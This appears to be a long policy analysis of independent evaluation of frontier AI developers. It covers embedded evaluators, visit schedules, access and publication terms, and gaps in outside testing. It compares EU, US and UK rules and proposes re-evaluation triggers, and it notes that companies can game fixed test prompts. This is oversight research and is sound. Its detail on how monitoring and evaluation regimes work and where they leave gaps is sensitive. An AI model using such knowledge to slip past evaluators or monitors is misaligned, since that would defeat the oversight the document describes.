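When the August exercise began, the first exercise's findings were almost five months old, and the chance that nothing material had changed had fallen to about 9%. The August exercise did little to update them because it covered one company and addressed a different question. METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company process in late 2026. On 5 November, nearly eight months after the first exercise's window closed, METR's list of publications still contained no newer assessment of Google's or Meta's internal agents.

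Delays before publication are not always bad for safety, because a company can use the time to fix what the evaluators found. OpenAI announced in October that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a wider system than the one METR's report described. The research exercise at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish within a week, although the evaluator there had only one company to negotiate with.

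### How long to stay and when to come

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes three options for how long an assessment lasts. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, because both sides know how much staff time and supervision they are committing. But nobody knows at the start how long the work will take, and a hard deadline discourages evaluators from following up unexpected findings. A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have finished agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence, perhaps with a maximum length. The OpenAI investigation started as a fixed visit and became something like a flexible one, but only because OpenAI was willing. The third option is to have evaluators at the company permanently.

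Visits that aren't continuous also need a timetable, and each arrangement has a weakness that a developer could exploit or simply fall into:

- Ad hoc visits happen when both sides want one. They suit a first trial, and METR's work at Anthropic in March was of this kind. But a company may be readier to invite evaluators when it expects a good result.
- Periodic visits happen on a schedule, such as every three months. Evaluators can compare results over time and check whether the company fixed old problems. The company can also prepare for them.
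- Event-based visits follow an event trigger, such as a serious incident, a big increase in capability or new permissions for internal agents. They put scarce evaluators where risk has changed. However, most triggers are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on its staff to report them.
- Unannounced visits show how the company works on an ordinary day. They are hard to arrange, because a newcomer may need vetting, a company laptop and someone to supervise her.

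The paper recommends that evaluators have a continuous presence inside AI companies, with periodic and event-triggered visits as a stopgap for companies that can't yet manage this. These arrangements can also be combined. For example, an evaluator who already has a desk and a login can make an unannounced check on any day.

### Access, publication and escalation

Evaluators and the company would agree on access rights before the work starts. Under the paper's standard, evaluators would have the same access as company staff who do similar risk assessments, or as the company's senior alignment researchers. The company could refuse requests for further access only if it had a specific reason and told the evaluators what it was. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why the Hugging Face investigators couldn't query the model. The agreement would also protect evaluators from legal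 action for honest work within the agreed scope.

Evaluators could publish nothing, only the fact and dates of a review, a summary of its findings, or a detailed report with evidence. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings but not disclosure that the assessment took place. This would be better than the silent exit in METR's four-company pilot, because readers would know that a company had allowed an assessment and then suppressed the result. The paper instead recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and that companies have only a narrow right to redact sensitive material.

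Someone at the company also has to act on the findings. The paper proposes that the developer make a senior employee formally responsible for responding. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, they could send a largely unredacted report to a government agency. Only this last step gives the evidence to someone outside the company who can act on it, but it requires an agency with the expertise to understand the report and the authority to respond.

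### The case for permanent evaluators

One argument for keeping evaluators inside a company continuously is that its systems change quickly. A company may give its agents new tools one week and alter its monitoring the next, and an evaluator who visits quarterly would learn of both only afterward. Resident evaluators could examine a change when it happens, test whether a repair still works a month later, and start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract. They would also need to learn the company's systems only once. The paper proposes that they publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

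Regulators in other industries already keep inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses can't produce meat for human consumption unless a federal inspector is present.

Those inspectors have legal authority, which voluntary evaluators lack, so the objection that permanent evaluators will become too friendly with their hosts is much stronger for voluntary evaluators. METR softened some decisions to protect its relationships, even in exercises that lasted only weeks. Evaluators who see the company's engineers every day will probably find criticism harder still. The paper suggests rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and imposing a waiting period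 before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or its competitors. Senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking some jobs of this kind.

These measures deal with friendship and future salaries, but not with the fear of losing access. METR refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers, but still felt the need to be careful. A resident whom the company can send home at a month's notice has the same reason to be careful, and more to lose. Continuous presence would therefore make evaluators more independent only if the agreement made it hard for the company to end their access early, or at least required a public announcement if it did.

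The staff time that residencies require is a weaker objection for the companies than for the evaluators. A frontier developer can easily vet a few visitors and appoint someone to look after them, since it already uses much the same procedures for the new staff it regularly hires. Evaluators have far fewer people. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff outside its leadership. Placing two residents at each of the four companies in its pilot would take eight of them, more than a quarter, and leave METR less time to test new models and develop better tests.

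Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage of evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Checking whether alignment methods will work on future models requires people as skilled as the companies' own senior researchers, and the companies want to hire the same people. It would be sensible to start with resident evaluators at one or two developers and use flexible visits elsewhere until there are more evaluators.

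Companies also worry about losing secrets, because a resident will overhear conversations and see plans unrelated to her work, and she may later join a competitor. But working on site is in some ways safer than working remotely, because the company can supply the laptop, log what she does and check what she takes away. Evaluators' own networks are targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which was for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

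The more serious problem for the public is that secrecy can make a long assessment almost impossible to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information, as well as other parties' confidential information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity was one of the two reasons McCandlish gave for removing most of METR's key evidence in November, so these terms might well have allowed the same redactions. Quarterly reports under these terms could each amount to a short statement of opinion. Evaluators could improve on this by stating which conclusions depend on missing evidence, and by showing the full version to a second evaluator independent of the company.

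### What the companies have promised and done

After the summer's incidents, Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team "ongoing access", desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea but did not commit to it.

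Only Amodei clearly promised a continuing arrangement. Soon after his promise, METR published a report on an eleven-week exercise at Anthropic in which it had unusually deep access to internal data. But McCandlish said that this work was separate from the commitment and had begun "well before" it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The visits to Anthropic in March and to OpenAI in July and August also came before the promises.

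As of early November, neither METR's list of publications nor McCandlish's statement mentioned a permanent team working in either company. Vetting and contracts take time, and another evaluator may have started without an announcement, so the companies may not have broken their promises. But it is too early to cite those promises as evidence that anyone is monitoring their internal systems. The companies could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing a start date, the evaluators' names and the terms on which the company could remove them.

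### What a developer can do during a gap

Until such teams exist, there will be access gaps. A developer can at least make clear what its older evidence covers. Anthropic's February argument about automated research, for example, explicitly applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and explained how its two reviews differed. The exact model matters as much as the date. The Substack writer thezvi points out that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

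A developer can also forecast how long a finding should hold. In its sabotage report of summer 2025, Anthropic argued that its assessment covered Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests informing such forecasts by asking a company's alignment researchers whether they expect current methods to remain reliable in three, six and twelve months. Evaluators could later compare the answers with what happened to learn how much to trust the researchers' next answers.

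Forecasts of this kind can be wrong if the pace of research changes. A safety margin meant to last a year would last about six months if the rate of progress doubled. In November METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident. A forecast is therefore most useful for setting the latest date for retesting, which a developer should bring forward if its models improve faster than expected.

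If one evaluator becomes unavailable, another may be able to take over. A substitute could cover an interruption like UK AISI's nine-week pause in its riskiest cyber tests, but would need the same depth of access. Developers could approve a second evaluator in advance and keep a standard contract ready, because they will lose weeks if they start vetting one only after the first becomes unavailable. METR and Redwood's joint work at OpenAI shows that people from different organisations can form a team at short notice. A substitute needs no permission to evaluate open-weight models, and METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement.

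When there is no substitute, the developer should disclose that no outsider has tested the current version, and why. It can't leave this to the evaluators. In its confidentiality rules, METR warns staff against even confirming that they lack access to something, because outsiders could infer what METR does have. The rule protects the companies that share secrets with METR, but it also means that an evaluator who has lost access may be unable to tell anyone. An honest developer would lose little by disclosing this. If developers did so routinely, readers would question a system card that left it out.

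The remaining option is to delay the release or restrict it to fewer users until someone can test the model. This protects customers and the public from flaws a test would catch, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the company's own use of the model. Anthropic's three new models of July to October were already helping its researchers before any public release. To limit that risk, a developer would also have to withhold new tools and permissions from its agents until an evaluator returned. That would slow its research, and companies have so far done it mainly after something went wrong. OpenAI temporarily slowed model development after the Hugging Face attack and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

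## What laws and codes require when outside testing is missing

In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, a company can lawfully release a frontier model that no outsider has tested, although in the EU it may have to justify doing so. The EU's code of practice contains duties to let outside evaluators test a model. The American state laws mostly require a company to disclose whether outsiders tested its model, and the company can meet that duty by truthfully stating that none did.

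### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing the Commission access to a model is one ground for a fine.

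UK AISI and CAISI have no power comparable to the Commission's. But the Commission can choose when to evaluate, and a lack of outside testing doesn't automatically trigger an evaluation. The Commission's AI Office also needs enough skilled people to carry one out. When they finished in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

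The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, but the Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The duty to use outsiders comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers these models. The code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign it can demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. For example, it might persuade the Commission that its own tests were enough.

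### Two exemptions from outside testing

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to supplement their own testing of a model with testing by qualified independent evaluators, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on a particular risk. The new model must score no higher on short tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

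The reference model does not need to have been tested by outsiders either. The company must have released it before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have put it through the code's full risk assessment and given the AI Office the report. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore release one model without outside testing because it found no evaluator, and later use that model to exempt another.

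The second exemption applies when a company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then take into account "the potential additional uncertainty arising from the absence of independent external evaluations" when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A company that uses the first exemption must allow for errors in its comparison of the two models, but it doesn't have to account for the lack of an external evaluation.

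A company that never looked for an evaluator, or looked too late because of its launch date, doesn't qualify for the second exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the company appoints an evaluator who then has to stop, as UK AISI did with its riskiest cyber tests in July 2026, or if a government forbids the test. The company could argue that it had tried and failed to appoint an evaluator, and the Commission could reply that another was available. The chapter's recitals favour whichever reading best serves the assessment and reduction of systemic risk, which would make the exemption narrow.

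The chapter doesn't specify how much weight a company should give the added uncertainty. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a clean outside test lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 2%. A company that accepted a chance of up to 5% could release the model after such a test but not without one, unless its own testing justified a lower figure. But companies write their own acceptance criteria, and a company could set its limit so high that a missing test would never change its decision.

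The AI Office can check for missing outside testing because each signatory must send it a Model Report by the time of release. The report must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. If no outsider tested the model, the report must also explain how the company qualified for an exemption. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The company may send all this through a secure channel, so the public may never read the explanation.

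### Testing after release and after updates

Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access after release, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. This access must cover the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with that access could have measured the underlying hacking ability that Fable 5's filters concealed. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

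The chapter protects these evaluators too. The company may not take legal or technical action against them for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided they meet five conditions, such as not misusing users' data and not deliberately disrupting the service. They must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. These terms are much better for an evaluator than a contract that requires the company's approval of the text. However, the protection appears to cover only evaluators the company has given this access, not researchers with ordinary accounts.

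Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an amount of training. These tests need not involve outsiders. Signatories must do a full assessment before release and another when something materially undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. The listed examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as requiring the full process before a significant update.

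A company must also send the AI Office a new report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the report if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

These rules address the problem of old evidence more directly than any of the American laws. Their main weakness is that the developer decides whether a change is material, as Kwon and Casper point out. A company can also reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, including an outside test. Reuse is sensible if only a filter has changed, but an outsider who can't see the change can't judge whether the old test still applies. For systems a company uses only internally, the main document the AI Office receives is the company's general safety framework, because the Model Report is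 due when a model goes on the market.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have AI safety laws that use the same basic template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it to resemble California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties start a year later.

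Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law excludes models trained with less computing power, however capable they are, which matters more as training becomes more efficient.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that includes "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The duty is only to disclose, so a developer can report that no outsider was involved and release the model the same day. Even so, these public reports would show how often companies release models without outside testing, which nobody can currently count.

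The law can also make a company's own promises enforceable. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty, so if it promised an outside test before every major release and then skipped one, the state's attorney general could take it to court.

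The prospect of penalties gives companies a reason to word their promises loosely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes OpenAI's framework, which commits the company to working with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the phrase "as appropriate". A company that had lost its evaluator could plausibly claim to have kept any of these promises.

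Large developers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. During an access gap, a company that advertised an outside test of its March model as evidence about a very different September model might mislead people, even if everything it said about the March test were true. The Illinois law isn't in force, and no court has decided such a case under it.

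Kwon and Casper, writing before New York amended its law, found that neither California nor New York had a way to verify companies' statements independently. Companies send officials quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, but not the data behind them. Illinois has partly filled this gap with an annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. According to Latham & Watkins, neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit.

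A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

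The audit checks whether the company complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure. The auditor has no clear right to test the model. She might confirm that a company followed its procedure for approving an update without learning whether the updated model could help someone build a weapon. An audit also covers a past period, so she might not discover a breach until many months after the release.

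The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a frontier developer. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 3%.

### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which gave the federal government its voluntary testing window of up to 30 days. Mondaq reports that the administration had earlier considered 90 days. Thirty days is about 21 business days, so a developer that granted the full period would narrowly meet the EU code's suggested minimum of 20 business days.

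The order does not create a duty to submit a model or give evaluators outside government a right of access, and it expressly rules out its use as authority for a licensing or approval system. Assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing voluntary work (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks. The public may therefore know that the government has examined a model without learning how well it did.

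Mondaq suggests that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The export directive on Fable 5, issued ten days after the order, showed that the government could shut a model down by other means. But pressure to satisfy the government gives a company no reason to let METR or a university test its models.

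A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would let federal regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that enforcement would apply only to systems released outside the company, and that regulators would need to know which companies to investigate.

### The UK's reliance on agreements

UK AISI has no statutory right to test a model. If a developer refuses access, the institute can't compel it to hand over the model or give a reason, and can't delay the launch. The developer also faces no fine for refusing. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the British government could ask for access, test whatever was publicly released and negotiate over the next model.

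Companies have made general promises to use outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British government published in 2024. These commitments are voluntary and don't bind a company to any particular evaluator. Anthropic, for example, could give early access only to American organisations and still be using outside evaluators.

The voluntary approach has worked better than its lack of legal force would suggest. The people who led the drafting of the EU chapter cited UK AISI as a model for the Commission because it had recruited leading experts, even though it had no regulation to enforce. Companies have reason to want those experts' help, and the institute had access to several major models before release in 2026. A law would not by itself create that expertise. But voluntary agreements are least reliable when the developer expects a bad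 result or its own government objects, and outside testing would be especially valuable in both situations.

### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction | Status | Right of access | Timing | Consequence of a gap | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; the code is voluntary | The Commission can demand access; signatories must appoint outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Before release, before a material update ships, and after release | Signatories explain it to the AI Office and, if they found no evaluator, allow for added uncertainty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
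| California: SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None for evaluators | Disclosure by the release of a new or substantially modified model | The company discloses how far outsiders were involved | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | From 1 January 2027 | None for evaluators | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois: SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audit from 1 January 2028 | The auditor sees records but has no clear right to test the model | Disclosure by release; audit every year | As in California; the audit may also reveal a broken promise to use evaluators | $1 million, then $3 million |
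| US federal: executive order | Signed 2 June 2026 | None; developers may offer access to the government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | None | None |
| UK | Voluntary agreements | None | As each developer agrees | None in law | None |

### An update two months after the last outside test

Suppose an outside evaluator finishes testing a model on 1 March 2028 and the company releases it that day. The company plans to release an update under the same name on 1 May. For the update, the company has trained the model further on programming and given it a tool for running code on remote computers. The company has signed the EU code, sells the model in all these jurisdictions and is large enough for the American laws to apply. Lawmakers have left those laws unchanged, and the model is above every computing threshold.

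In the EU, the company must first decide whether the update materially undermines its March safety argument. The code's list of examples includes both more training and a new tool, so the company would struggle to argue that nothing relevant had changed. If it concluded that the change wasn't material, it could release the update without a new assessment, and its next report to the AI Office would be due by 1 September if the model is among its most capable.

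If the change is material, the company must complete a new assessment before 1 May. The outside-testing exemption applies to each risk separately. The update may be no better at biology than the March version, so the company could rely on the March test for biological weapons. It probably scores higher on hacking, so the company needs an outside evaluator for that risk.

The timetable is tight if the company has no evaluator ready. A public call of 20 business days followed by a test of 20 business days takes eight weeks, or 56 days, and there are 61 days between 1 March and 1 May. The company would have to start looking within days of finishing the last test, or delay the update. If it searched properly and found nobody, it could still release the update, provided it recorded this, allowed for the added uncertainty and judged the risk acceptable.

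In California, New York and Illinois, the company would have to publish a new report only if the update made the model "substantially modified". Under the Illinois law, the company describes in its framework how it decides this. If the update qualified, the company could write that an outsider had tested the March version and nobody had tested the May one. The Illinois auditor might later find that the company had applied its own criteria wrongly, but by then customers could have been using the update for months. The federal government and UK AISI could ask for access before 1 May, and the company could refuse both.

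### Triggers for disclosure and new tests

Much of this example depends on what counts as a material or substantial change. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard found no complete link between tested and deployed models, propose replacing such terms with three kinds of event trigger:

- A capability trigger applies when an update moves a model's scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly changes how often it refuses a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The developer must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
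- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount, even though its name hasn't changed. The developer must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the developer changes something around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters, tools, routing or computing budget. The developer must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

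In the example, the new code-running tool would set off the component trigger even if the company considered it unimportant. The extra training would set off the capability trigger if the model's programming or hacking scores rose far enough. Outsiders would therefore learn that the March test no longer covered the whole product. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and leave open which behaviours matter and how large a change should count.

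The triggers would work best if developers measured each update against the last version that an outsider tested. If they compared each version only with the one before, a long series of 2% improvements would never reach a 5% threshold, however large their combined effect.

A trigger for re-evaluation also doesn't ensure that an outsider does the testing. Abraham and Bucknall want the re-evaluation that the AI Act already requires of developers, who can do it themselves unless the code obliges them to bring in outsiders. Regulators could make the triggers useful during an access gap by requiring the company's notice to identify the last version that an outsider tested.

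### Legal protection for testers

Outsiders can check whether a drift trigger has been met by comparing a model's answers over time, but some companies' terms of use may forbid this. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also propose a safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing and academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to be open about their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. Abraham and Bucknall point to similar protections in copyright law and financial regulation, and for whistleblowers.

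The earlier proposal by Longpre and colleagues asked companies themselves to commit not to sue researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The second commitment is important because a statute that protected them only from lawsuits would still let companies suspend the accounts that researchers need.

The non-commercial condition keeps a competitor from passing off market research as safety work, but it could also exclude specialist companies that sell evaluations, which do some of the most demanding tests. A rule based on the purpose of each test would be fairer, though harder to apply. A safe harbour protects only the testing that a researcher can already do, so it doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

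### Cost, gaming and national security

Developers can reasonably object to the amount of work this would take. If a system changes materially every two months and each change requires an outside test of 20 business days, evaluators spend 120 business days a year on one system, almost half the working year. A field of a few hundred people couldn't do this for every frontier product. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their triggers would raise compliance costs and reduce the flexibility companies get from silent updates. They reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already follow rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

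Strict triggers could delay safety repairs. A filter that blocks a newly discovered jailbreak may significantly change how often a model refuses requests, which would set off the capability trigger. Under the EU code, a change that only makes the model safer shouldn't undermine the company's safety argument, so the company could release it at once. Regulators who adopted the triggers could also let companies release urgent repairs at once and require the tests afterwards. For small changes, they could accept a short repeat of the relevant tests to limit the work involved.

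Companies can also game fixed thresholds. If a company knows which prompts the regulator uses, it can keep the model's answers to those prompts steady while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem. Prompts sent through the company's API stay secret only if the company doesn't keep them. The EU code forbids signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission, but an evaluator can't easily check that they comply.

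National security is the hardest objection to answer because outsiders usually can't see the evidence for it. A government may reasonably want to repair its own networks before foreign testers receive a powerful hacking model. This was the stated reason for the US-first request of September 2026. The laws make some allowance for such concerns. EU signatories can redact their reports where national security law requires it, and Illinois permits redactions on similar grounds.

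A signatory that could not give foreign testers access to a model could still meet the EU code's outside-testing requirement by appointing American testers. The code requires evaluators to have suitable expertise and security and to be willing to protect confidential information, but it doesn't restrict their nationality. If the US government forbade a company to give the European Commission access and the Commission demanded it, however, the company couldn't obey both, and the code has no procedure for resolving the conflict.

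Security is a much weaker reason for hiding that no outsider has tested a model. An attacker gains little from learning this, and can already find out whether a public model has changed. A company could keep its filters, its weights and even the reason for the missing tests secret, and still tell customers which version outsiders last tested and when.
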